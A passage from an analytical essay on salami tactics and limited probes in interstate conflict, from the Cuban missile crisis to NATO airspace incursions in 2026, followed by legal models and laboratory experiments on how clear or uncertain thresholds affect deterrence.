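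Kennedy drew this red line just beyond what he thought the Soviet Union had done, which meant he could announce it without having to act on it at once. But Khrushchev had approved the missile deployment in the spring, and the first missiles were already on their way, so Kennedy was unknowingly asking him to reverse a decision rather than refrain from making one.

On 11 September 1962 the Soviet government announced that its arms for Cuba were purely defensive and that it did not need missile sites abroad. Its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told Kennedy much the same in person on 18 October, four days after an American aircraft had photographed missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy (1962), in *JFK speech Oct 22 1962*, cited his two September warnings and accused the Soviet Union of deliberately defying them.

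The nuclear missiles were far too large a step to count as a slice, but the smaller steps before them helped conceal their arrival. Kennedy had accepted antiaircraft missiles and technicians, so more ships carrying military cargo were weak evidence of a nuclear deployment. The secrecy suggests that Khrushchev expected an open deployment to meet resistance and hoped to present Kennedy with a fait accompli. Historians still argue over whether he mainly wanted to protect Cuba from invasion, improve the nuclear balance or gain leverage over Berlin.

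Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, compares this choice with an immediate attack in a simplified game. After an attack, the Soviet Union would have had to choose between fighting and a humiliating loss. With the blockade, it had to decide whether to run the blockade, knowing that the United States would then prefer to fight. As in the Berlin airlift, the other side had to take the next dangerous step. Khrushchev removed the missiles, but crossing the line still gained him a US promise not to invade Cuba and a secret US agreement to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey.

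### A submarine base, or a training exercise?

The settlement was itself vague in places. In early August 1970 a Soviet diplomat asked Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, to confirm the understanding of 1962. Six weeks later, Kissinger (1970), in *Recent Soviet Naval Activity in Cuba*, reported that aerial photographs had confirmed the construction of a probable submarine base at Cienfuegos, on Cuba's south coast. A tender, a ship that supplies and repairs submarines, had arrived there. According to White House notes in the CIA's *Talking Points for Congressional Briefing*, a base would let Soviet submarines spend much more time on patrol off the American coast, and would be comparable to an American facility on Turkey's Black Sea coast. Nixon wrote on one of Kissinger's memoranda that he wanted missiles in Turkey or a submarine base in the Black Sea as "trading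 stock".

Kissinger warned publicly that the United States would view a strategic base with the utmost seriousness. Two hours later, according to his memoir, excerpted in Time, he told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the base could not remain, but that Washington would treat the affair as a training exercise if the ships left. Dobrynin asked whether the United States thought the 1962 understanding had been violated. Kissinger wrote in a memorandum to Nixon that he had called this a legalistic question and pointed out that the United States had taken drastic action in 1962 without any understanding. He thus avoided a debate about whether a tender counted as an offensive weapon.

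The tender left Cienfuegos on 10 October, and the Pentagon then said the Soviet Union was probably not building a base, according to a note in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Kissinger had acknowledged that the situation must look ambiguous from outside but insisted that the White House had no doubts. The episode has most of the features of a limited probe. The facility was small and ambiguous, the ships could leave quickly, and the Soviet Union had first tried to get the American promise reaffirmed. But it could also have been a routine expansion of naval visits that Washington interpreted as a challenge.

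In this case the defender supplied the excuse, which probably helped to get the ships out but also made it easier to try again. In 1971 the tender and some submarines were reportedly returning, and Kissinger complained to Dobrynin again. The submarines weren't nuclear-powered this time, but he argued that the tender alone made Cienfuegos a base. The second attempt was harder to object to because it was closer to an ordinary port visit.

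### Shells across the Taiwan Strait

After losing the Chinese civil war in 1949, Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists held Taiwan and several small islands close to the mainland, including Quemoy, also called Jinmen. In September 1954, Communist forces began shelling Quemoy, five days before a conference in Manila to create a regional anti-communist alliance. The China Project's *The Taiwan Strait Crisis of 1954-55 and specter of nuclear war* (2020) describes eight months of bombardment that killed hundreds of people. The Nationalists lost some islands farther north but kept Quemoy. They also gained an American defence treaty that clearly covered Taiwan but left the commitment to the offshore islands vague.

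Mao Zedong probed again on 23 August 1958, when his forces began shelling Quemoy. Halperin's *1958 Taiwan Straits Crisis*, a once-classified US government study, reports that they opened the attack with some 40,000 shells. Artillery and patrol boats then kept supplies from landing until American ships began escorting convoys on 7 September. After that, Mao could maintain the blockade only by risking hits on American ships. During the crisis, American commanders pressed for authority to use nuclear weapons, as the History News Network recounts. The crisis ebbed when Mao's forces broke off their attacks and left Quemoy in Nationalist hands.

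Halperin calls the opening attack a "probe", and an essay from the Hudson Institute argues that the vague American commitment to the islands made them a less risky target for Mao than Taiwan. Both accounts fit George and Smoke's view that an ambiguous commitment invites a limited probe. But Mao may have had other reasons. In *Inside Story of the Decision Making during the Shelling of Jinmen*, Wu (1994) recalls learning at a meeting that evening that the decision to shell the islands followed the American landing in Lebanon in July. Xiao and Lin describe secret contacts between Chiang's government and Beijing before and during the crisis and a tacit consensus about the islands' status. If Mao was content to leave Quemoy with Chiang, its survival is weak evidence that American threats saved it.

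### American flights over the Soviet Union

The United States was probing too. President Eisenhower authorised secret reconnaissance flights over Soviet territory, part of a programme that remained classified for decades, according to Hall's *The First Reconnaissance Overflights of the Soviet Union*. One operation, Project Homerun, sent American aircraft over the North Pole almost daily between March and May 1956 to photograph the Soviet Arctic. The Black Vault's *Project Homerun* counts 156 sorties. When Moscow complained, Washington blamed "navigational difficulties", which must have been hard to believe after so many flights.

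The flights' main purpose was to gather intelligence, and the Americans kept the photographs whatever the Soviet Union did next, so each flight was closer to a slice than a probe. But the flights also tested Soviet defences, and the defenders had little way of knowing what an approaching aircraft was for. Homerun, for example, used reconnaissance versions of the B-47, a bomber that could carry nuclear weapons.

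Soviet leaders hid many of the early overflights from their own public. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early Overflights*, they were reluctant to admit that they couldn't stop the flights. They failed to act because they lacked the means, not because they tolerated the intrusions. The two look much alike to a prober, but a threshold that depends on means can drop suddenly when the defender acquires a better weapon.

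The CIA's high-altitude U-2 aircraft began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956. The Soviets sent a protest note, but the flights later resumed, and the CIA also tried to make the aircraft harder to detect by radar (CIA, 1992). On 1 May 1960, a Soviet missile brought one down near Sverdlovsk. The US government said a weather research plane had strayed off course, and Khrushchev then revealed that he had the pilot alive. Eisenhower ended the overflights.

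## How well have small steps worked in recent gray-zone conflicts?

The *gray zone* is hostile activity between states that stays below open armed attack. Changes of territory can be counted, unlike much other gray-zone activity. The political scientist Dan Altman, the source of the nine-to-one ratio mentioned earlier, counted 105 seizures of territory by fait accompli between 1918 and 2015, but only 12 cases in which a state ceded territory under a public threat. His 12 cases exclude threats made in private, so the true number of coerced cessions is probably higher, but it would take more than 90 additional cases to match the number of seizures.

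These figures compare two ways of gaining land and don't measure how likely a seizure is to last. Some famous seizures didn't last. Argentina took the Falkland Islands from Britain in April 1982 with little bloodshed and lost them in a ten-week war. In 1999 Pakistani troops occupied heights near Kargil, in Kashmir, that Indian soldiers had left for the winter, and India went to war to get them back.

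In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), Altman argues that conquest changed in form more than it declined. Before 1945, challengers often started a war and then occupied a large area, but since then they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid war. They have increasingly chosen places with few inhabitants and no garrison, where the defender is less likely to fight, but Altman still regards each attempt as a gamble. Kargil had no garrison the winter it was seized, and the Falklands had a very small one, yet both seizures led to war.

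### Georgia and Ukraine, 2008 to 2014

The modern case study in *Salami Tactics* is Russia's expansion into Georgia and Ukraine. As in Cold War Berlin, the retaliation that mattered most would have come from someone other than the party losing ground. Russia could defeat Georgia, and probably Ukraine as it was in 2014, but it had reason to fear a war with the United States and its allies. In April 2008 NATO declared that both countries would one day become members, without giving a date. Russia could see from this where the alliance might expand next, but neither country gained any protection.

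In Georgia, the largest step was a short war with a disputed beginning rather than a small, incremental move. Abkhazia and South Ossetia had broken away from Georgia in the early 1990s with Russian support. On the night of 7 August 2008, after weeks of skirmishes, Georgian forces shelled the South Ossetian capital. The Russian army drove them out, advanced well beyond the region, and stopped after five days. Russia recognised both regions as independent states later that month. An inquiry for the European Union concluded in 2009 that the Georgian shelling had started the open war and that much of the Russian military action went far beyond reasonable defence.

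Russia used salami tactics in Georgia after the war. Maass gives the example of Russia quietly extending border fences there. Moving a fence a few hundred metres may take a farmer's orchard or cut off a village road. Georgia had just lost a war over the whole region and could hardly start another over so little land. Western governments had even less reason to fight, and in 2009 the United States was trying to repair its relations with Russia.

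Armed men seized Crimea's regional parliament early on 27 February 2014, a few hours before lawmakers in Kyiv voted in a new interim government. Ukrainian troops on the peninsula mostly stayed in their bases and did not fire, and Russia annexed Crimea on 18 March. Western states punished Russia with sanctions and suspension from the G8 group of large economies, but did not threaten to reverse the annexation.

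Russia tried something similar in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, where armed men seized public buildings that April. This time Ukraine fought back. By August its army was close to defeating the separatists, and Russia sent in regular units to rescue them while denying it. A ceasefire in February 2015 left the separatists holding about a third of the two Donbas regions. The front line barely moved over the next seven years, and by the beginning of 2022 the war had killed about 14,000 people.

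Russia took Crimea in under three weeks, but much the same method then stalled. One possible reason, based on Maass's model, is that a defender who expects further losses will fight over smaller things. After Crimea, no one in Kyiv could treat an occupied town hall as an isolated event. But Crimea was also an unusually easy target, because Russia already had a large naval base there and many residents welcomed its troops. The comparison can't show how much of the difference came from what Ukraine had learned and how much came from these local advantages.

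### Reefs and shoals in the South China Sea

China claims most of the South China Sea, including the Spratly Islands. Vietnam, the Philippines, Malaysia, Brunei and Taiwan also claim parts of the Spratlys. According to Maass, China has expanded its influence in the region through patrols and construction rather than conquest, negotiation or arbitration.

China built on Mischief Reef in stages. In early 1995 the Philippines discovered Chinese huts on stilts there, which China described as shelters for fishermen. Between late 2013 and 2015, Chinese dredgers turned Mischief and six other reefs into artificial islands totalling about 13 square kilometres. President Xi Jinping said in Washington in September 2015 that China did not intend to militarise the Spratlys. By 2018 three of the islands had long military runways, and US officials were reporting missiles on them.

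No government was going to fire on the dredgers building China's artificial islands in the South China Sea, and once a runway exists, removing it means bombing it. The United States sent warships close to the islands from October 2015 to dispute China's legal claims, and in July 2016 an international tribunal rejected the basis of most of those claims. China ignored the ruling and kept the islands. But it had occupied all seven reefs by 1995, so the building programme greatly increased their military value without taking anything new from a rival.

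Taking reefs from a rival has been harder. China gained control of Scarborough Shoal in 2012, after a stand-off in which the Philippine ships left and the Chinese ships stayed. In 2016 American officials feared that China would build an island there too, and President Obama reportedly warned Xi against it. China had not built one by the end of 2025. The warning may be the reason, or China may have been content to control the shoal with patrols.

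The Philippines created a fait accompli at Second Thomas Shoal in 1999 by deliberately running an old warship, the *Sierra Madre*, aground on the reef. It has kept a few marines aboard ever since, and China could remove them only by force. Since 2019 the United States has said explicitly that its defence treaty with the Philippines covers an armed attack on Philippine forces anywhere in the South China Sea. The ship therefore serves as a tripwire, because an attack on the marines could bring in the United States.

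China's coastguard has rammed boats supplying the Sierra Madre, the Philippine ship grounded at Second Thomas Shoal, and sprayed them with water cannon. In May 2024 the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr, said that if a wilful act killed a Filipino, it would come very close to an act of war. Less than three weeks later, Chinese personnel with knives and axes boarded Philippine boats at the shoal, and a sailor lost a thumb. In July the two governments reached an arrangement on supply missions. Marcos's warning may have discouraged killing, but it didn't stop violence just short of it. Still, after 25 years China had not dislodged the handful of marines on the ship, whereas it had built islands on undefended reefs in about two years.

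### What crossed into NATO airspace?

In Georgia, Ukraine and the South China Sea, the challenger wanted to keep what it took. A drone that crosses a border for half an hour takes nothing, so if the crossing is deliberate, it is closer to a probe than to a salami tactic.

NATO's founding treaty treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all, but each member decides what help to give. The treaty doesn't specify how large an attack has to be to count, and Russia has never openly attacked a member, so the threshold is untested. The table lists some of the best-documented incidents since September 2025.

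| Date | Country | What entered | What the defenders did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 Sept 2025 | Poland | About 20 drones | Polish and allied jets shot some down |
| 19 Sept 2025 | Estonia | Three fighter jets | Allied jets intercepted them |
| 19 May 2026 | Estonia | One drone | A Romanian jet shot it down |
| 8 June 2026 | Latvia | One drone | A French jet shot it down |
| August 2026 | Latvia | One drone | NATO jets shot it down |
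| 15 Sept 2026 | Lithuania | One drone, probably armed | Italian jets shot it down |
| 18 Oct 2026 | Lithuania | One armed drone | Jets found it on radar but couldn't see it, and it crashed |
| 11 Nov 2026 | Lithuania | One drone | Jets tried twice to shoot it down and failed |
| 20 Nov 2026 | Poland | A cruise missile and two other objects | The defence minister condemned a "provocation" |
| 23 Nov 2026 | Poland | One reconnaissance drone | Commanders authorised fire, then held it |
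| 27 Nov 2026 | Latvia | One drone | Jets and an interceptor drone took off |

Several of these aircraft were not Russian. The Straits Times' *NATO fighter shoots down drone in Lithuania* (2026) says that all three drones the Baltic mission destroyed between May and August were stray Ukrainian ones. Ukraine had stepped up long-range attacks on Russia, including around the Baltic Sea, and a damaged or jammed drone can easily stray into a neighbouring country. The armed drone that crashed in October was probably Ukrainian too. Daily Baltic's *Sinkevičius says drone that crashed in Lithuania carried explosives* (2026) reports that Lithuania's prime minister, Mindaugas Sinkevičius, cited the debris and information from Ukraine that it had lost contact with a drone during an attack.

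The drone of 15 September is harder to classify. It most likely came from Belarus, a close ally of Russia, and flew past the edges of populated areas for about 30 minutes before Italian jets shot it down near the village of Pratkūnai. The commander of the Lithuanian air force said it was "likely" carrying explosives, but officials declined to say who had sent it, according to ABC News' *NATO jets down drone in Lithuanian airspace* (2026). Some headlines that day called it Russian. On 16 September the defence minister, Robertas Kaunas, was still urging people not to speculate (Lrytas' *Kaunas is the ongoing investigation into the downed drone*, 2026), and Sinkevičius said it might take time to find out where the drone had been heading. By 20 September, Daily Baltic's *NATO shifted Baltic air policing to air defence mission in August* (2026) was describing it as "probably Russian". Even if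 the drone was Russian, that doesn't establish whether anyone aimed it at Lithuania.

Polish officials were much less hesitant in November. On the 20th, defence minister Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz said that a Russian Kh-101 cruise missile, a second object that was probably also a missile, and what was most likely a jet-powered drone had entered Polish airspace. Poland was about to hold exercises with other supporters of Ukraine, and several foreign defence ministers were in the country. He called the timing "no accident", according to The Moscow Times' *Poland Condemns Russian 'Provocation' After 3 Airspace Violations* (2026). That inference is reasonable but weak, because Russia launches so many weapons at Ukraine that some will stray on days when Poland is hosting ministers, and Russian cruise missiles had already crossed Polish airspace in December 2023 and March 2024.

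Three nights later a Russian reconnaissance drone crossed the border near Dorohusk. YAC News' *Russian drone crossed into Poland deliberately, Zalewski says* (2026) reports that the Polish politician Paweł Zalewski called the crossing deliberate. Russia was conducting long-range strikes on Ukraine at the time, so a navigation error is possible here too. The Latvian crossing of 27 November remains unexplained. *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (Cole, 2026) reports that Latvia's military could not identify the drone's origin, and that the governor of Russia's Leningrad region had reported a Ukrainian drone attack.

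The evidence of intent is strongest for the two incidents of September 2025. A single drone can stray by accident, but about twenty entering Poland in one night are harder to explain that way. Poland accused Russia of sending them deliberately, while Russia said it had not planned to hit any targets there and Belarus blamed jamming. The fighters over Estonia had pilots, and the Estonian government said they stayed for 12 minutes with their transponders off. Russia denied that they had left international airspace. In all of these cases, the public evidence is circumstantial and Russia has not admitted a deliberate violation.

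A violation reveals little if innocent parties often commit it too. Ukraine's drone campaign has therefore given Russia better cover than any denial could. If NATO jets meet a lone drone over the Baltic states, recent incidents give them good reason to think it is Ukrainian. But four shootdowns are too few to estimate how likely that is, and the drones NATO shoots down aren't a random sample of those that cross the border.

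### What did NATO change?

NATO jets have patrolled the Baltic states since 2004, and for 22 years they usually responded to intruders by flying alongside them. In July 2026, Lithuania's president, Gitanas Nausėda, said that these escorts suited peacetime and were "a kind of deterrence" because they showed that the alliance was paying attention, as quoted in NV's *NATO authorizes Baltic fighter jets to shoot down drones and aerial threats*. Although an escort may embarrass a pilot, it has no effect on a drone.

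At a summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, the allies agreed to turn this "air policing" mission into an "air defence" one. The change lets forces use NATO's whole air defence system, including ground-based weapons, to intercept aerial attacks, according to the Estonian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Minister Tsahkna in Ankara* (2026). It also gives one of Estonia's air bases a permanent NATO role. Grosswald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission* adds that authority to open fire moves from national capitals to NATO's supreme commander in Europe, although countries may still restrict what their own jets do. The new mission began on 1 August.

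Pilots had already fired the mission's first shots before the new rules, over Estonia in May and Latvia in June, and NATO's command made the decision both times. The summit partly turned this improvised practice into a standing one. That matters for a prober because a drone has time to leave if the defender must consult several capitals about each one.

Shooting down a drone also avoids some of the attribution problem, because the defender needs to know only that it is dangerous and doesn't belong there. Retaliation against the wrong country could be disastrous, but NATO destroyed three Ukrainian drones without harming its relations with Ukraine. But the sender loses very little. If Russia is probing, it gives up one drone and learns how quickly the jets arrived.

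Results since August have been mixed. Bad weather hid the drone that crashed in October. On 11 November, jets twice failed to hit a drone over Lithuania, according to Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026). Vivdych's *Kh-101s, a helicopter, and drones* (2026) reports that Poland's military held its fire on 23 November because the drone was turning east. Holding fire on a departing drone is sensible, since debris falls on someone's land, but it also lets a prober test how far in a drone can fly before it has to turn round.

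The day before the September shootdown, NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, also threatened a different penalty, saying that Russian strikes close to the alliance's territory would lead it to increase its support for Ukraine. More weapons for Ukraine would hurt Russia far more than the loss of a drone. But the allies were going to send weapons anyway, so Russia can't easily tell which weapons are punishment for a particular strike.

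### Do weak responses invite the next step?

Many European officials believe that small steps are working for Russia. Experts and diplomats interviewed for Euronews' *NATO's deterrence increasingly undermined by lack of response to Russian 'hybrid' attacks* (2026) argue that Europe's failure to respond properly is weakening NATO's ability to deter and making the Kremlin more willing to take risks. On this view, each incident that brings only a statement of condemnation makes the next one more attractive, and the sequence from Georgia to Crimea to the Donbas is a warning.

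Those who hold the opposing view point out that Russia has not openly attacked the depots and railways in Poland that handle Western weapons bound for Ukraine, though it attacks the same cargo once it crosses the border. Russia has strong reasons to attack them, because Poland has been the main route for these weapons for almost five years and the weapons have killed a great many Russian soldiers. If Russia confines itself to drones and deniable acts where NATO's threat applies, the threat is presumably restraining it. In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder made a related argument, now known as the stability–instability paradox, that when neither side dares to start a nuclear war, both may feel safer using violence at lower levels.

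Both views can be true of events so far, because a deterrent can hold against open attack while the defender loses ground below the threshold, as in the repeated game with violations of every size. But if weak responses encourage Russia to go further, its violations should grow until one is an attack, whereas if the main threat is working, they should level off below some ceiling.

The incidents so far don't show whether the incursions are escalating. About twenty drones entered Poland in one night in September 2025, while the Polish incidents of November 2026 involved three objects and then one, so the numbers haven't grown steadily. But most of the 2025 drones seem to have been unarmed decoys, and one of the November 2026 objects was a cruise missile. Whether that counts as escalation depends on whether Russia meant the missile to enter Poland, which nobody has proved. Nor can anyone yet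 tell whether the new mission has discouraged Russia. Stray Ukrainian drones would keep arriving even if it had, and defenders who watch the sky more closely will find more objects.

### The probes that nobody attempted

A deeper problem with all of these cases is that a prober chooses when to act. Suppose a state has a hundred opportunities to take a slice. It does nothing in the sixty where the defender looks firm, tries the other forty, and succeeds in thirty. A historian who sees only the attempts will find that small steps succeed three times out of four, even though the defenders kept what they had in seventy of the hundred cases.

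Altman's 105 seizures have this limitation because states picked their moment, often at an ungarrisoned spot, and nobody can count the times a commander decided against seizing a well-defended one. The gap between the 105 seizures and the 12 gains made by threats may also exist partly because a state with a good chance of seizing land doesn't bother to threaten. If the 12 states that gained land by threats had tried to seize it instead, they might have ended up at war.

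Lists of incidents also miss some successes, such as a drone that no radar detected or a fence moved forward gradually without anyone measuring it. Omitting these successes makes small steps look less effective than they are. Omitting steps that were never attempted has the opposite effect, and there is little reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

Comparing firm responses with weak ones doesn't reliably show whether firmness works, because defenders tend to resist the probers that worry them most. Suppose probers with a plan try again after 80 per cent of weak responses and 50 per cent of firm ones, while opportunists try again after 20 per cent of weak responses and 10 per cent of firm ones. Firmness deters both groups. But if defenders resist only the planners, further attempts will follow 50 per cent of firm responses and only 20 per cent of weak ones, and firmness will seem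 to provoke aggression. If they resist only the opportunists, further attempts will follow 10 per cent of firm responses and 80 per cent of weak ones, and firmness will look far more effective than it is. Those who read Georgia and Crimea as a warning rely on a handful of cases with this flaw.

### Was the invasion of 2022 another slice?

On 24 February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine from several directions and sent a column towards Kyiv. One interpretation is that the success of smaller land seizures in 2008 and 2014, whose consequences Russia could bear, led it to conclude that others would tolerate a much larger one. Gieczewski's model allows for a sudden jump of this kind after a long run of unpunished violations. The earlier seizures also helped Russia militarily. Its forces advancing from Crimea captured the city of Kherson within about a week, while the northern column failed to take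 Kyiv and withdrew.

The alternative explanation is that Russia had no small steps left that would have achieved its aim. It wanted influence over the whole of Ukraine, especially over Ukraine's relations with the West, but eight years of pressure had pushed Ukraine the other way. Ukraine's army had improved, its public had become more hostile to Russia, and the front in the Donbas was stuck.

Events just before the invasion favour this second interpretation. On 19 January President Biden said publicly that a "minor incursion" might leave the allies arguing about how to respond. The White House quickly corrected him, but the remark was still a strong hint that a small step might succeed. On 21 February Russia recognised the two separatist republics in the Donbas as independent. It could then have moved troops openly into the areas they already held and stopped there. That would have been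 a typical salami slice and would probably have divided the allies. Three days later Russia launched a full invasion instead. If it had still expected small steps to get it what it wanted, it would have had little reason to take that gamble.

The weak responses of 2008 and 2014 may still have made the 2022 invasion look less risky than it was. Russia seems to have expected Ukraine to collapse quickly, and its experience in Crimea would have encouraged that belief. But Crimea was poor evidence by then, because the Ukrainian army that had stayed in its bases in 2014 had since spent eight years fighting in the Donbas.

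## What kind of threshold and response holds up against small steps?

Probers choose which deterrents to test, so the historical record is a poor guide to which ones would hold. Models, legal theory and laboratory experiments allow fairer comparisons, although they simplify a great deal. They bear on how clearly a defender should define a threshold and what the defender should do when someone crosses it.

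### Clear, vague and natural lines

A clear line is easy to enforce. The defender's own officials know when to act, its allies can check whether it did, and the prober can't plausibly claim a misunderstanding. But the prober also learns how much it can do without triggering a response. The violence at Second Thomas Shoal, for example, stopped just short of the killing that the Philippine president had warned against.

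Critics of clear lines often cite a speech that Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, gave in January 1950. He described an American defence perimeter that left out South Korea, and North Korea invaded five months later. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling says he knows of no decisive evidence that the speech influenced the attackers. Acheson also mentioned American obligations to the United Nations, which would cover a country like South Korea, so he did not clearly give permission to invade.

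A vague commitment makes it harder for the prober to tell what will trigger a response, but it also makes it easier for the defender to avoid responding. In Schelling's account of the Berlin Wall, the West had a precise commitment to West Berlin but an ambiguous one to the city as a whole, and Soviet leaders could expect the West to prefer the lenient interpretation. He thought the wall might never have gone up if the West had somehow obliged itself to knock it down.

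A precise threshold also needs to stand out. A limit of 50 soldiers is precise, but the fifty-first soldier looks much like the fiftieth, and the defender will struggle to explain why that one is worth a fight. Schelling's example of a stronger line is the American homeland. If the United States let an enemy have California, it could not convince anyone that it would fight for Texas. A stand at the Mississippi would be slightly more believable than one at any other line east of the Rockies, because a great river stands out more than an arbitrary line on the plains. In his earlier work, Schelling called such a place a *focal point*, an option that people settle on because they expect others to notice it too.

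The most natural threshold is usually "none at all". But innocent parties cross it by accident, and a defender who forgives the accidents makes the threshold vague again. A defender can hold the line at zero only if it has a response mild enough to use on a lost patrol.

The defender also has to use that response when its threshold is crossed. Colas (2022) observed in *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* that Russians had been proclaiming red lines since February 2022, and that the West had crossed many of them without any reaction. After that, a new Russian red line was weaker evidence of what Russia would do.

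Dan Altman, whose counts of seizures appeared earlier, is also sceptical of announcements. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, calls a clear declaratory policy "no panacea". He counts 36 attempts to seize islands since 1918, of which only the Falklands led to war, and finds that no third party ever fired a shot to defend the victim. An ally that promises to protect an island is therefore promising something without precedent. (Nobody can count the islands that such promises kept safe.)

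### What an uncertain line does to the prober

Courts face a similar problem when a law requires "reasonable care" and nobody knows in advance what a judge will consider reasonable. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, show that this uncertainty has two opposing effects. It encourages offenders to go further because they may escape punishment, but it also encourages caution because each step back improves their chance of complying with the law. The size and shape of the penalty determine which effect is stronger.

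Suppose a prober can take up to 15 units and gains 1 from each. The line is either set at 10 and known to both sides, or equally likely to be anywhere between 5 and 15.

| Penalty for crossing the line | Prober takes, if the line is known | Prober takes, if the line is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 8 | 10 | 15 |
| 1.25 for each unit over the line | 10 | 13 |
| 2 for each unit over the line | 10 | 10 |

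When the prober doesn't know where the line is, each unit it takes beyond 5 raises the chance of having crossed the line by 10 percentage points. With a penalty of 20, each of those units adds 2 to the expected penalty and only 1 to the gain, so the prober stops at 5. With a penalty of 8, each unit adds only 0.8 to the expected penalty, so the prober takes everything, even though the same penalty would deter it from crossing a line whose location it knew.

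The last two penalties start from zero and grow with the violation. The first step past 5 then carries almost no expected penalty, because the prober has probably not crossed the line and, if it has, only slightly. Calfee and Craswell prove that a penalty equal to the extra harm done beyond an uncertain line always deters too little. They propose dividing the penalty by the chance of punishment at the level the defender wants. That chance is one half at 10 units, so the penalty has to be 2 per unit rather than 1. They warn against applying the same correction to a penalty that starts with a large jump, since fear of the jump already restrains the offender. They published a journal article on the subject, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986), the following year.

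An uncertain line can hurt both sides. With a penalty of 8, the defender loses 15 units instead of 10, and the prober's expected gain falls from 10 to 7. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) reports a similar result for firms, which lose from greater legal uncertainty when larger violations are more likely to lead to enforcement. *Probabilistic Compliance*, a law review article, argues that people tend to take more compliant positions when there is less uncertainty, but that the effect on optimal deterrence is ambiguous.

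Vagueness therefore suits a defender with a heavy penalty that everyone believes it would use. A defender facing small steps is rarely in that position, because it would hesitate to use a heavy penalty against them. It will usually do better with a definite line and a penalty that jumps, even modestly, as soon as the line is crossed. The legal model also assumes that the offender decides only once, but a prober that can return every month may be able to narrow down an uncertain line by testing it.

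### Experiments with an uncertain threshold

Economists studying climate change have tested uncertain thresholds in the laboratory. In Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played a game in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip handed in paid each member of the group €0.05. If a group handed in fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. The players announced nonbinding targets and pledges before deciding how many chips to hand in.

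When the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of the ten groups reached it. When they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups reached it. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, average contributions fell from 151 chips to 77. Nine groups were then certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had a 7 per cent chance of escaping it.

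The players' incentives explain the collapse. With a known threshold, a player who expects the others to hand in 135 chips can save €15 by adding the last 15, which cost €6. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, an additional expensive chip still costs €1, but it reduces the chance of the loss by at most 1 in 100, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and pays back only €0.05. All ten players get these benefits, so the chip is worth €2 to the group, but no selfish player buys it. In a range only 10 chips wide, the same chip can be worth €1.55 to its buyer. By this reasoning, cooperation should fail once the range is wider than $15/0.95 \approx 15.8$ chips.

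Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested that prediction with five ranges and 500 students in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*.

| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
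| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The break falls between ranges of 10 and 20 chips, as the theory predicts. The results in the first and last rows exactly match those in the 2012 paper, so the two papers probably share those groups and provide somewhat less evidence than two separate experiments would.

In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play ten rounds in groups of six, so that players could see how others behaved, which a single round doesn't allow. If a group missed the threshold, its members lost 90 per cent of their remaining money. Nine out of ten groups contributed at least $120 when they knew the threshold was $120, but only three out of ten did when it could be anything from $0 to $240. Other groups started with that wide range and learned halfway through that it had narrowed.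 Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 made little difference, as four out of ten groups reached $120. Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised contributions significantly in the later rounds, and seven out of ten groups reached $120, although with so few groups the increase from three to seven could be due to chance. Only two of those seven gave the $132 needed to be sure of avoiding the loss.

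Barrett and Dannenberg describe a climate tipping point as a punishment imposed by "Mother Nature", and conclude that an uncertain one fails as a deterrent. The comparison with a defender's threat holds in part, because crossing a line can bring a penalty in both cases. But the climate penalty follows automatically, whereas a defender may decide that carrying out its threat isn't worthwhile. The threat in the experiments is also perfectly credible, and credibility is the hardest thing for a real defender to achieve.

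The number of players matters even more. Cooperation failed because ten people shared one threshold and each counted only their own losses. A single player responsible for the whole group's money would have bought all 200 chips to be safe, just as the prober in the earlier example stopped at 5 when the penalty was 20. The experiments therefore apply better to a limit that many parties push against at once, such as a fishing quota or a norm that a dozen governments each violate slightly, and they don't show that a lone prober will ignore an uncertain line.

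Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm in these experiments. This is consistent with Schelling's account of West Berlin, where the boundary was exact but the response was uncertain, since the West threatened only to start "a process that may quickly get out of hand". But even the smallest possible loss in the experiment, €10, was more than a player's share of the cost of avoiding it, so the players were not in the position of a prober who thinks there may be no response at all.

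### Leaving the next dangerous step to the prober

The "last clear chance" doctrine in accident law puts responsibility on whichever party was last able to prevent a collision. Schelling argues that in a confrontation, the side that leaves the other with that last chance often has the advantage. The Greek commander Xenophon, threatened with an attack, placed his soldiers with their backs to an impassable ravine. They could not retreat, so the enemy had to decide whether there would be a battle.

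After a successful salami slice, the defender has to decide whether to start a fight. A tripwire shifts that decision to the prober, who has to attack the troops already there to advance. If a defender would lose 5 by giving up a slice and 20 by responding, it will let the slice go. But if taking the slice also means overrunning a garrison whose loss the defender values at 40, doing nothing means losing 45, and the defender will respond. The garrison doesn't have to be able to win. Schelling wrote that the American soldiers in Berlin could die in a way that guaranteed the matter would not end there.

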